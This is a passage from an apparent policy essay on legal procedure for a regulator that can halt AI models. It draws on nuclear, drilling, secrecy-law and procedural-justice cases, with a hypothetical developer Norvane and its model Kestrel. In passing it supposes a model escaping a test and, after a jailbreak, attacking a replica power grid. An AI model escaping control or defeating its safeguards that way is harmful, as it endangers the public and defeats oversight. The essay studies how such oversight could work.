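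The NRC rejected most of this. NRC chairman Meserve (2003) replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the agency had never required absolute proof and would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. He added that the staff had been right about the nozzles, because the cracks were within the range they had predicted and none was an immediate danger. He argued that judging the decision by the hole was hindsight, since the hole was a different problem that nobody had been looking for.

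The case for waiting was poor even on what the NRC knew at the time, though Meserve has a point about hindsight. One NRC official described FirstEnergy's precautions as "window dressing". The NRC had estimated a yearly chance of about 1 in 50 that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious loss of coolant, and it used FirstEnergy's estimate that such an accident would damage the core about 1 time in 370. Together, these give a yearly chance of core damage of roughly 1 in 18,500. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet even that estimate was higher than the agency generally accepts.

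Fear of litigation was only one of several causes. The inspector general thought that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had mattered a great deal, but Meserve denied this. The 31 December deadline was another weakness, because the staff had chosen it for convenience and had no good answer when the commissioners' advisers asked why 5 January would be any worse. GAO added that the NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down and had borrowed guidance written for licence amendments.

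If the order had gone out, a hearing would probably not have kept the reactor running. A list of documents in NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002) includes a draft order, apparently this one, marked "Effective Immediately". The staff feared the work a hearing would take and the chance of losing it.

The incentives also favored letting the plant run. An NRC official who ordered a shutdown might have to defend the order in detail before a judge, but the officials who let the plant run did not have to defend their decision to anyone, and they took a year to write down their reasons. A body that can halt AI models could correct some of this imbalance by requiring written reasons for a decision not to halt, at least where its staff have drafted an order. It could also state the standard of proof in terms that its engineers will use. The legal test at the NRC was "reasonable assurance", but many of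 the staff told the investigators that they would not act without proof.

### A drilling ban that lasted 25 days

Officials who worry about losing in court sometimes do lose. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, and oil poured out for almost three months. On 28 May the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to all drilling of new deepwater wells, including 33 already under way. Nobody yet knew exactly why the rig had failed. Companies that served the drilling industry, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, sued on 7 June. A court heard the case two weeks later and blocked the ban the next day.

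Feldman (2010), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, held that the companies would probably succeed in showing that the department had acted arbitrarily, because its reasons did not support such a broad ban. He did not say that every ban would be illegal. The department's safety report discussed the risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the ban began at 500 feet. The report did not analyse the danger from the 33 rigs, and there was no sign that the department had considered anything narrower, such as stopping each rig until it met the new safety rules. The department also wrote in the report that seven experts had reviewed its recommendations, but it had added the blanket ban after they saw the draft, and five of them had never agreed to it.

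A careful official would have avoided some of these faults, but the judge also objected to the precautionary reasoning. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. They may be if they share its fault, so when an aircraft fails for an unknown reason, there is a case for grounding others of the same design until someone finds the cause. The department had some evidence of a shared weakness, because the devices meant to cut through the drill pipe in an emergency had failed on three of six rigs in one test. Feldman did not see how this supported a ban at 500 feet. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) criticised him for ignoring the emergency and for giving little attention to Congress's intention that drilling should stop when the environment needs protection.

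That criticism matters for AI because the cause of a failure may stay unknown for a long time. If one model escapes from a test and its developer can't explain why, a regulator may want to pause similar models at other companies. A judge who thinks like Feldman would ask for evidence about each of those models.

However, the ruling did little to bring drilling back. On 8 July the appeals court refused to reinstate the ban because the government had not shown that irreparable harm was likely, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). The court left the department free to ask again if deepwater drilling was about to start. Four days later the department replaced the ban with a new one that had the same scope, fuller reasons and much more evidence. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), the later appeal ruling, quotes an industry lawyer who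 attended a meeting with officials in late June and took their talk of a second ban as a signal that restarting wasn't worth the expense. The new ban stayed in force until 12 October.

So the department lost 20 days and had to explain itself properly. The episode was also somewhat unfair to the companies. No court ever decided whether the department had the power to stop all drilling for six months, because the department lifted the second ban first. Feldman held the government in contempt for its "determined disregard" of his order and awarded the companies about $530,000 in costs and fees, but the appeals court reversed this because the order had not forbidden a new ban.

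### Compared with the pace of AI releases

The releases of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 were 17 days apart, which is shorter than any of the delays in these cases.

| Case | Delay | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Makena | About 2.5 years from proposal to withdrawal | The drug stayed on the market |
| Contested mine citations | 587 days on average in 2009 | Operators had to fix the hazard, but the violation did not count towards a pattern |
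| Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit | 6.5 months from petition to judgment | The Pentagon's designation stayed in force |
| Davis-Besse | 47 days past the deadline | The reactor ran |
| Hornbeck | 20 days between the court's order and the new ban | Drilling was legal, but companies expected a new ban |

If a company had contested an order against a model on the day Fable 5 came out, and the case had taken as long as the average mine case in 2009, the ruling would come in January 2028. If the model kept running until then, the order would achieve almost nothing, because customers can start using a new model within hours and thieves need to copy its weights only once. The developer would probably also have replaced the model with a stronger one that the order didn't cover, and the regulator would have to start again. An automatic stay is a drawback in a factory case, but it would make a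 power to halt AI models close to useless.

Because new models come out so quickly, delay is also much worse for a company whose model has been shut off. A mine that wins its case after 587 days still has its coal, but by then few people will want the developer's model, so the halt will have had the effect of a final judgment whatever the court decides.

Fast hearings are possible. Feldman ruled 15 days after the companies sued, slightly less than the time Anthropic's models were switched off. He could rule quickly partly because he asked only whether the department's reasons supported its ban, which he could answer by reading what it had written. If a court had to decide for itself how dangerous a model is, it would need experts and probably tests, and two weeks would barely be enough.

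## Can the evidence be tested without leaking it?

The harm a leak from a hearing could do depends on what the evidence is and who already has it.

| Evidence | Does the developer already have it? | Who could misuse a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Anyone with the computers to run the model |
| Ways of defeating the safeguards | Not always, since outsiders find many of them | Any user, while the model is running |
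| Weapons-related test results | Its own, but not a government's classified ones | Terrorists, and states that want such weapons |
| Intelligence sources | No | The group or state that the source is watching |
| Trade secrets | Its own, but not those of rivals in a comparison test | Rivals |

When the party is the developer, most of the evidence concerns something it built. Showing Norvane a test of Kestrel therefore adds little risk, and the leaks to worry about are to the public, rivals and other states. Norvane also needs to know how the tester got past its safeguards, because only Norvane can repair them. If the tester used the version Norvane runs on its own servers, the company's logs may already contain the whole exchange. Anthropic says that in June 2026 officials gave it only an oral account of the jailbreak. For the same reasons, they had little need for that restriction.

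Legion, a customer that sued over the June order, had no inside knowledge of the model, so a court would have more reason to limit what Legion could read.

The model's weights, the most valuable item on the list, need not come to court, because an expert can test the model on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. A method of defeating the model's safeguards also loses most of its value once the model is off, so it is safer to argue the case while the model is halted. The exception is a method that also works on other models, as some do.

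### The hydrogen bomb article

A lawsuit can help spread a secret even if nobody in the courtroom reveals it. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction, one of the few in American history against a publication, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* quotes his reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". During the appeal, other publications printed their own accounts of the bomb. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

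Morland had no access to secret documents. He worked from public sources and interviews, so other people could do the same, and the lawsuit gave them a reason to try. To win, the government also had to show that the article was dangerous, which meant showing that it was right. The court's opinion, reproduced by Issues in Internet Law, cites an affidavit from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had helped to build the first atomic bombs. The affidavit confirmed to anyone who read the opinion that sizeable portions of the article described the essential design of the weapon.

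The damage was probably small, since Macmillan notes that none of the published articles gave precise details of how to design a bomb. The case is also weak evidence that hearings leak, because the judge took the most sensitive technical evidence in private and the new accounts came from outsiders. It does show that an official announcement can prompt outsiders to publish a secret when they are able to find it for themselves.

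That is often true of AI models. If the Authority announced that a certain kind of instruction makes Kestrel attack power grids, thousands of users might try to find it that same evening. The Authority could avoid this by keeping its reasons sealed until the model is off or Norvane has fixed the fault. American law similarly allows a judge to review the seizure of a failing bank under seal within 24 hours.

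### The American answer to "graymail"

Sealing keeps the public out, but it doesn't help when the secret has to be kept from the party itself. US criminal courts handle this under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Congress passed it to deal with "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets at trial unless the prosecution drops the case. Prosecutors used to have to guess which secrets would come out. The Act makes both sides settle this before the trial:

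1. The defence gives notice of the classified information it expects to reveal.
2. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if the government asks for one, whether that information is relevant and admissible.
3. If it is, the government may offer a substitute, such as a summary or a written admission of the facts that the secret would prove.
4. The judge accepts the substitute only if it leaves the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence.
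5. If the judge rejects the substitute and the attorney general still forbids disclosure, the prosecution pays for it. The judge can strike out a witness's evidence or dismiss the charges.

Judges have used the last step, dismissal. In 1989 a court dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, after the attorney general refused to let certain secrets be disclosed at the trial.

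The Act covers only criminal cases, so Norvane could not use it to fight a suspension order. Its first four steps would suit an AI hearing well, but the fifth is harder to copy. When a prosecution collapses, one defendant goes free, but if the Authority had to drop its order to protect an informant, Kestrel would go back online. A law for AI could soften the penalty, for example by excluding the secret evidence but letting the order stand if the rest still justifies it.

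### Special advocates and the gist

British civil courts can decide a case on evidence that one side never sees. Parliament extended this "closed material procedure" to ordinary civil cases in 2013. Before that, a court that accepted a claim of secrecy usually had to exclude the evidence for both sides.

The government usually starts the process by asking the court to allow closed evidence. The attorney general then appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party's interests. The party almost always chooses the advocate, but the advocate takes no instructions from the party (Chamberlain 2026, in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*). The advocate and the party can talk freely until the advocate has seen the closed evidence. After that, the advocate needs permission to consult the party or its ordinary lawyers, according to the UK government's *Closed material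 procedure* (2024).

The advocate first argues that some of the material need not be secret. The court may order the government to release parts of it, or a summary known as the gist. The advocate then challenges the rest in a closed hearing, and the judge usually writes two judgments, one of them secret.

The standard for how much the gist must contain comes from *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The European Court of Human Rights held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The court gave the example of an allegation that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, which he can answer with an alibi even if he never learns who informed on him. If he knows only that the government thinks he is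 a terrorist, he can't answer. Later that year, nine British Law Lords applied the ruling to people under control orders, which restricted suspects' movements without a trial, according to the UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others*.

A gist about Kestrel could follow the same pattern. It would state the date of the test, the version of the model and its filter, how the tester set up the replica of the grid, and what Kestrel did, but it could leave out the instructions. Norvane could then reply that it had replaced the filter, or that no real grid uses the replica's factory password. But the person writing the gist has to realise that the password matters. A special advocate with no technical training might read the full transcripts and miss it, so the advocate would need help from a cleared engineer.

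British judges don't apply the full duty to every case. In early 2026 they held that it did not apply to a man challenging the seizure of his phone (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026). For companies, the closest case is *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2024). The government had ordered LetterOne, an investment group, to sell a broadband company on national security grounds. LetterOne challenged the order and lost, in a case where the government relied partly on closed evidence. LexBlog reads the ruling as entitling a company to the gist of the security risks while the government is reviewing its case, but not to full disclosure.

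The case was slow. The government applied to use closed evidence in April 2023, and the judgment came 19 months later, in November 2024, according to the dates in the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). That is about three times as long as the D.C. Circuit took in the Anthropic case.

The General Court of the European Union, which hears companies' challenges to EU decisions, can be even more secretive. Under Article 105 of its rules (General Court, 2015), a party can give the judges security-sensitive material and ask them to withhold it from the other side. The judges check whether the material is relevant and confidential, and whether they could give the other side a summary instead. If even a summary would reveal too much and the material is essential, they may rule on it without showing the other side anything. The rules do not provide for a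 special advocate. EU Law Analysis (2018) argues that withholding everything is unlawful because the affected person must always be told the gist of the evidence, and *Closed evidence in EU courts* (*Common Market Law Review*) reaches the same view on human rights grounds. No published ruling appears to have relied on this power, so it is hard to say how the court would use it.

### How well do special advocates work?

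The best official evidence is the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), a review by Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge. He concluded that the procedure had met its main aim. He thought that almost every case in which a court allowed closed evidence would otherwise have not gone ahead or been settled, because one side could not have used its evidence.

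The procedure sometimes helps the excluded party. The Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged British arms exports to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal. Ouseley found that the campaign could win only because the judges saw closed material, which overcame the usual presumption that officials had acted properly. A company fighting a shutdown order might benefit in the same way if the Authority's secret file contained a test that the company's model had passed.

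Ouseley could not measure whether the decisions were correct, and he said that nobody could know how the cases would have ended without the procedure. He was clearer that it slows cases down, since searching for documents, arguing about disclosure, moving between open and closed hearings and writing two judgments all take time. The government blamed the delays on the advocates for asking for too much, and the advocates thought the government had no reason to hurry. In an extreme case from the Ministry of Justice's latest figures, the police in Northern Ireland applied in January 2016 to use closed evidence against two plaintiffs, and the court dismissed the plaintiffs' claims in spring 2025.

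In the conclusions, Ouseley doesn't mention any leak by a special advocate. This is somewhat reassuring, because advocates often keep the material in safes at their own offices, and Chamberlain says that disclosing some of it could put lives at risk. But a public report might omit a leak that the government wanted to keep quiet, and only a few dozen people have ever been special advocates.

The advocates are much less satisfied. In 2012, fifty of them opposed extending the procedure to ordinary civil cases, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for “inherently unfair” secret trials* (2012). In April 2024, 25 advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the attorney general that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. According to the same blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), their reasons were that they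 lacked proper support, their pay scale had not changed since 2001, and the government had not responded to Ouseley's recommendations, some of which were urgent.

The government responded six weeks later. It accepted several changes to the court rules but refused to let advocates attend settlement talks, saying that they had little to contribute there and might endanger secret material in an insecure room. Many damages claims end in a settlement, and the excluded party must then judge an offer without advice from the only person on its side who has seen all the evidence. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024), one of the most experienced advocates, called the response a profound disappointment.

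Advocates stand to gain from better pay and more staff, but apart from the judges, they are the only people outside government who see how the system works. Most of their complaints in 2024 concerned support that a government could pay for, which is easier than guaranteeing their independence.

On 20 January 2026 a team from the Government Legal Department opened the safe of a special advocate, Rachel Toney, while she was out. Staff at her chambers let them in. The team included someone from the group of lawyers opposing her client, a Guantanamo detainee who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. They took her notes, along with files from an earlier case that she had been using, effectively, to argue for more disclosure. Less than an hour before, she had emailed to say she did not agree to the notes being removed, but the team had not seen the email.

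Chamberlain, the judge in the case, found no unlawful search and no improper purpose. The intelligence service had real security reasons for wanting the files back, and the team had sealed them in tamper-proof bags and returned them after a hearing in February. But Chamberlain called the opposing team's presence "glaringly inappropriate" and thought the episode was likely to damage excluded parties' confidence. He also found no basis for reporting Toney to her professional regulator, which lawyers at MI5 and its foreign counterpart had considered.

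An AI authority would face the same conflict if its own security staff controlled the advocate's safe, computer and clearance. The General Court adopted separate security rules for its secret files, with a special marking, FIDUCIA (General Court, 2016), so a court can at least run its own storage. An AI authority could easily adopt similar rules and deny its litigators access to the storage.

### Which AI evidence needs this treatment?

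Using closed evidence is slow and makes errors harder to catch, so it makes sense only for things the developer doesn't know and could misuse. These are mostly intelligence sources and classified knowledge about weapons. The Authority could instead let a few named Norvane engineers read Kestrel's transcripts in a secure room, with penalties for passing them on.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would also give the developer more of the evidence than the public. At a hearing on an emergency order, the Commerce Secretary would have to give the developer any technical assessment and "all information on which the Secretary relied". When publishing a final order, the Secretary could leave out trade secrets, details of safeguards and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but would have to explain why. A separate provision on audits would let developers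 require outside auditors to read sensitive material on the premises and would let developers restrict note-taking and copying.

The hearing clause makes no exception for classified material. An official who needs to protect an informant would therefore have a reason to base the order on test results rather than the informant's evidence. This probably improves accuracy, since Norvane can check a test, but the lack of an exception could rule out an order in the rare case where intelligence is the only evidence.

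Secrecy claims also need to be reviewed by someone who can reject them, because officials may withhold material that could safely be public, as the Defense Department did with its record on Anthropic.

### Evidence from rival intelligence services

A national authority can vet its own judges and lawyers, but an international one might have to judge American intelligence about a Chinese model, or the reverse. Each country grants its own security clearances. The United States would be unlikely to clear an advocate chosen by China, and China would not trust one chosen by the United States. Both might accept citizens of a third country, but the service that owned the evidence would still decide what to show them, much as states decide what secret material to share with the UN Ombudsperson, who reviews terrorism sanctions.

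Intelligence agencies often receive material from foreign partners on a promise of confidentiality, a category that a 2012 report in the House of Lords papers singled out. An agency would need its partner's consent to show such material to an international panel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, ran into this problem with Iran. Member states had given it documents that seemed to describe work on a nuclear warhead. The agency reported in May 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries. It may have been lying, but a state that can't examine a document has an easy excuse for not answering it, and other states have little basis for judging that excuse.

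A court may refuse to go on with a case. In June 2008, shortly before the International Criminal Court's first trial was due to start, its judges suspended the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. The prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents, mostly from the United Nations, by promising to keep them confidential. Some might have helped Lubanga, but the prosecutor could not show them to him or even to the judges. The court's founding treaty allows such promises only for material that helps the prosecutor find other evidence, and the judges thought he had used them far too widely. They let the case resume that November, after the providers had agreed to let the judges see the documents.

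Treating intelligence as a lead would work better for AI than for most crimes, because a tester can often rerun a model, while nobody can rerun a past event such as a meeting at a training camp. If a spy reports that Kestrel can attack power grids, the international body can run its own test of Kestrel and present the results at the hearing without naming the spy. Norvane, or the state behind it, can ask for the test to be repeated. Publishing the results would still be dangerous, but there would be no special reason to withhold them from the accused.

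This fails when the body can't reach the model. Suppose a satellite image and an intercepted call suggest that a government is training a forbidden model in its own data centre, and the state that intercepted the call won't share the recording. The body could not responsibly order a halt just because the recording exists. It could ask for an inspection, which does much less harm than a halt if the suspicion is wrong. A treaty could therefore accept undisclosed intelligence as grounds for an inspection but not for a halt. If the government then turned the inspectors away, the body could use that refusal as evidence without revealing the intercept.

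## Does fair procedure make companies more willing to comply?

An authority that wants to test a model needs the developer's help, and supporters of due process expect companies to cooperate more if they feel fairly treated. Most of the evidence comes from encounters between ordinary people and the police, and there is much less about companies. People who feel fairly treated obey the law slightly more, but researchers disagree about whether the fair treatment is the cause.

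### The theory

In a 1975 book on how people react to legal procedures, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker split a dispute into a stage where the parties present their case and a stage where someone decides it. People were willing to let a third party decide as long as they controlled how they presented their arguments and had enough time to do so. Researchers call this the "voice" effect. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), a review of 183 studies of fairness in organisations, counts it among the most replicated findings in the field.

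Other researchers soon added more criteria. Gerald Leventhal thought people see a procedure as fair if officials apply it consistently, have no stake in the result, use accurate information, can correct their mistakes, act ethically and take account of everyone affected. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag added how officials behave while carrying out the procedure, such as whether they are polite and explain what they are doing.

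Tom Tyler, a social psychologist, built a theory of obedience on this work in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In the usual version of the theory, fair procedure consists of voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. CPHLR's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a guide for public health lawyers, treats the first two as fair decision-making and the other two as fair treatment of people. According to the theory, people who experience all four come to see the authority as legitimate, meaning that it has a right to their obedience. They then obey because they think they should, even when nobody is likely to catch them.

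Deterrence theory explains obedience by the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose Norvane, the imaginary developer of Kestrel, could earn $10 million by ignoring a rule, with a 10% chance of a $50 million fine. The expected penalty is only $5 million, so a company that cares only about profit will ignore the rule. To deter it, the Authority could raise the fine above $100 million or inspect often enough to catch more than 20% of offenders. If Tyler is right, the Authority could also make Norvane's managers feel obliged to comply by treating the company fairly, which would be cheaper than either.

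### How strong is the link?

The broadest estimate comes from *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018), which combines 196 correlations from 64 studies, with 95 separate samples and about 112,000 people. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.

| Link | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
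|---|---|---|
| Feeling fairly treated and seeing the authority as legitimate | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Seeing the authority as legitimate and complying | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Feeling fairly treated and complying | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The correlations in the last row are small. In a town where half the people feel fairly treated and half obey the law, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of those who feel fairly treated obey, compared with 45% of the others. A correlation of 0.06 would mean 53% compared with 47%.

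Walters and Bolger also checked whether fairness affects compliance directly or only through legitimacy. In the studies that followed people over time, the direct effect was practically zero (−0.007). This is consistent with Tyler's theory, in which fairness works through legitimacy. Fairness did predict legitimacy, with a strength of about 0.32, and legitimacy predicted compliance, with a strength of about 0.22. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.07, so a regulator that greatly improved its reputation for fairness should expect only a slight improvement in compliance.

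Fair treatment may not be what leads people to comply. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, see no good evidence that policies to treat people more fairly make the law seem more legitimate and so increase compliance. They think family, neighbourhood and history shape people's opinions of the police over a lifetime, so a few encounters with an officer are unlikely to change them.

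The link between fair treatment and compliance may also run backwards. Trinkner et al. (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, note that people who already respect the police may judge the same treatment as fairer, or that people who obey the law may come to think better of the police. Walters and Bolger describe an earlier study that points this way, in which Walters followed 1,142 young men with long records of delinquency. Those who saw the law as more legitimate at 18 felt more fairly treated at 19, but feeling fairly treated at 18 did not predict their view of the law's legitimacy a year later. The same could easily happen with companies. A company that follows the rules may get short, friendly inspections, so its managers may tell researchers that the inspectors are fair.

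Posch's thesis, which draws on several randomised experiments, concludes that procedural justice has a central causal role. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* accepts that three decades of research have shown a convincing association, but finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to be fair will substantially improve cooperation.

Part of Nagin and Telep's argument applies less to AI than to street crime. They doubt that fair treatment by the police reduces crimes such as assault and theft, because people have long accepted the laws against them, whatever they think of the police. A rule that developers must report certain test results doesn't have that long-standing acceptance. Managers with no moral view of the rule may care more about whether they respect the agency that wrote it, so fair treatment might have a larger effect on their compliance. This is a guess, because the studies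 were about other kinds of law.

### Three police trials

A randomised trial assigns the fairer treatment by chance, so people's willingness to comply can't affect who receives it. The best-known trial took place in Queensland, Australia, where police ran 60 roadblocks between December 2009 and June 2010 to test drivers for alcohol. The normal test took less than 20 seconds. At half the roadblocks, chosen at random, officers worked from a card. They told drivers that the stop was random, explained why police were worried about drink-driving, asked for ideas on preventing crime, and thanked the drivers.

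These drivers rated the stop as fairer and were more satisfied with the officer, according to *Queensland Community Engagement Trial*, a profile in the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database. The stop changed how 17.4% of them thought about the police, compared with 12.5% of the other drivers. For views on drink-driving, the figures were 18% and 15%. But drivers reported only whether their views had changed, so some may have changed for the worse.

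The drivers also reported more compliance, but this meant doing what the officers told them during the stop, at a roadblock with six to ten officers. It is weak evidence about whether they obey the law. All these results come from questionnaires that drivers filled in afterwards, and only 13% of drivers returned one.

Scottish police tried something similar over the winter of 2013–14, with the opposite result. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, randomly divided 20 road policing units into two groups. In one group, officers worked through a list of key messages at each stop and gave the driver a leaflet. Ratings of fairness and satisfaction improved over the period only in the other group. The new approach had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on their legitimacy.

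The Scottish result is fairly weak evidence of harm. The effects on fairness and satisfaction were significant only at the 10% level, and drivers returned just 816 of 12,431 questionnaires. Two units, both in the comparison group, accounted for 39% of the replies. Still, all seven measures that MacQueen and Bradford tested moved in the wrong direction.

The researchers could not tell why, but the officers may have had little to improve. They already explained the stops and tried to put drivers at ease, and most drivers were happy with them. The list may also have made the stops longer and the officers more stilted. A regulator could make the same mistake by replacing a weekly call between engineers with formal notices and scripted meetings.

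*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough of the three trials, which covered 28 officers and 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half the officers took a 40-hour course in procedural justice and patrolled half of the streets for nine months. The other officers had a half-day of training and concentrated only on reducing crime. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts.

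The course led officers to give people more chance to speak, act more neutrally and be disrespectful less often. They also made over 60% fewer arrests than the other officers, but recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower than on the other officers' streets, after adjusting for earlier differences.

That should reassure anyone who fears that a polite authority will look weak. But people living on those streets did not see the police as fairer or more legitimate than people on the other streets did, though they were less likely to say that officers harassed people or used too much force. Weisburd and colleagues say their findings do not support the overall theory.

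If crime really fell, legitimacy was probably not the reason. Part of the recorded fall could be due to the trained officers making fewer arrests, since an arrest usually produces a crime report. But the effect was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers in both groups made few arrests, which weakens that explanation. Calls from the public did not fall significantly, and the difference in recorded crime was no longer significant after the trial ended. Residents' views of the police barely changed, perhaps because officers without the training also did much of the policing on these streets.

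*Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, a 2013 review by Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, found a similar gap. Police programmes that used at least one ingredient of procedural justice improved people's satisfaction, confidence, compliance and cooperation. The effect on legitimacy was also positive, but it alone was not statistically significant. That may not matter to a regulator who just wants better behaviour, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that due process will build a lasting sense of duty.

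### Nursing homes and taxpayers

Walters and Bolger's list of samples includes students, drivers, prisoners and taxpayers, but no companies. The closest evidence comes from Australian nursing homes, which Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied around 1990. Like AI developers, the homes were organisations that had to satisfy a government agency, though most were small and had one person in charge.

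Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, asked 341 chief executives how fair they found the regulatory process and compared their answers with changes in their organisations' compliance. They found "only mixed support" for the theory that fair procedure improves compliance. Of the aspects of fairness they measured, only control, which in this field usually means having a say in the process, had a significant link with changes in compliance.

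Control is close to the right to be heard. Correctability, meaning that the authority can put a wrong decision right, is the aspect closest to a right of appeal, and on its own it had no significant link with compliance. But it would be unwise to rely on one significant result out of several. If a researcher tests five unrelated aspects at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass by luck.

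Trust may help as well. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) found that, among 410 nursing homes, compliance improved more where there was trust between inspectors and the home. However, inspectors were more distrustful of homes that seemed likely to slip into poor care, so good care may have caused some of the trust rather than the reverse.

The evidence for deterrence was no stronger in the same industry. In *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) found partial support for the idea that organisations comply better when the person in charge thinks the authorities are likely to detect violations. A nursing home regulator would therefore have had some reason both to be fair and to inspect often, and little reason to give up either for the other.

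Like companies, taxpayers can plan ahead, keep records and pay for advice. The psychologist Michael Wenzel surveyed 2,040 Australians and found that those who thought the tax office had treated them fairly were more likely to report that they complied. The result is open to doubt because people were reporting on their own compliance. Kristina Murphy, Ben Bradford and Jonathan Jackson followed 359 Australian tax offenders over time, and the American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness Works* (2015) cited their study as support for fairness in the courts. Walters and Bolger put the correlation between fair treatment and compliance in that study at 0.11, almost exactly the average for all the studies they combined.

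There is also some evidence that managers care about fairness only when they deal with the regulator themselves. In an experiment that asked professionals about hypothetical corporate offences, fairness and legitimacy affected their answers only if the manager had direct contact with the authorities. Their answers had no financial consequences, so the result might not hold for a real decision with a lot of money at stake.

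### Would it work on an AI developer?

When the Authority orders a company to switch off a public model, fair procedure probably does little to increase compliance, because anyone can check whether the company obeyed. The Authority could check Kestrel, for example, by trying to log in. If fines could reach $20 million a day, as in the kill switch bill, deterrence theory suggests that most large developers would obey, as Anthropic did in June 2026 without a hearing.

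Developers also have lawyers, boards and investors, who are less likely than the head of a nursing home to act on hurt feelings. Psychologists give two explanations for the voice effect. The first is that people value a hearing because they may win something by it, and the second is that respectful treatment assures them that they are valued members of a group. The first applies directly to a company, but the second can only work through the people who run it, and they may have to justify their decisions to shareholders.

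A company is also likely to judge the procedure partly by the result. Colquitt and colleagues note that people see procedures as fairer when the outcome favours them. If Norvane loses, it may call the hearing unfair even if the Authority ran it well.

The small number of developers helps here because the same officials and engineers will deal with each other repeatedly, and such direct contact seemed to matter in the experiment with managers. The phone call that might have closed Davis-Besse early and the mine safety agency's conferences suggest that informal conversations can achieve a lot. The benefit of the conferences was less litigation, though, since mine operators had to fix the hazards anyway.

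Competition makes consistency, the first item on Leventhal's list, especially important. Norvane may accept three weeks offline if its rivals face the same test, but it will resent even a short halt if a competitor whose model has the same fault stays online and takes its customers. Anthropic based its defence of Fable 5 on this kind of comparison with other models. The Authority could prevent much of this resentment by running its test on similar models as soon as it halts the first one, and by telling every developer what result would lead to a halt. A right of appeal would help Norvane less, because a court reviewing the order against Kestrel will not normally order the Authority to test other developers' models.

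A trial like the one in the three American cities is unlikely to settle whether fair procedure makes AI companies more willing to comply. There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups, and if the Authority deliberately treated half of them worse, the developers would soon find out.

### Volunteering bad news

Goodwill probably matters more when the Authority depends on a developer for information. The Authority can check for itself whether Kestrel is online, but it can't see a failed test on Norvane's own computers or an incident that only three engineers know about. Deterrence is weak in those cases because concealment is unlikely to be detected.

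Suppose Norvane finds a dangerous fault in Kestrel. If it reports the fault, the Authority will halt the model for months, which will cost the company $200 million. If it says nothing, there is a 5% chance that the Authority will find out, order the same halt and add a fine. If Norvane considers only money, it will report the fault only if the fine is more than $3.8 billion. Now suppose that a company that reports a fault gets a quick hearing and a chance to repair it, so that the interruption costs $20 million, while a company that hides one still faces the long halt if it is caught. Norvane will then report the fault if the fine is more than $200 million.

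This argument for fair procedure applies even to a company that cares only about money, so it doesn't depend on Tyler's theory. Norvane needs to be able to rely on the Authority to listen to its engineers and lift the halt once they have fixed the fault, and a right to two years of appeals would add little to that.

Goodwill among staff could add to this. An engineer who has found the agency's experts competent and fair may be quicker to call them, and may argue for disclosure inside the company. There is little research on this. Walters and Bolger counted only compliance with the law and left out cooperation, which includes volunteering information to the authorities, so we can't tell from their low figures whether fairness would help here. Mazerolle and colleagues found more compliance and cooperation, but they measured the two together, and they studied members of the public who dealt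 with police officers.

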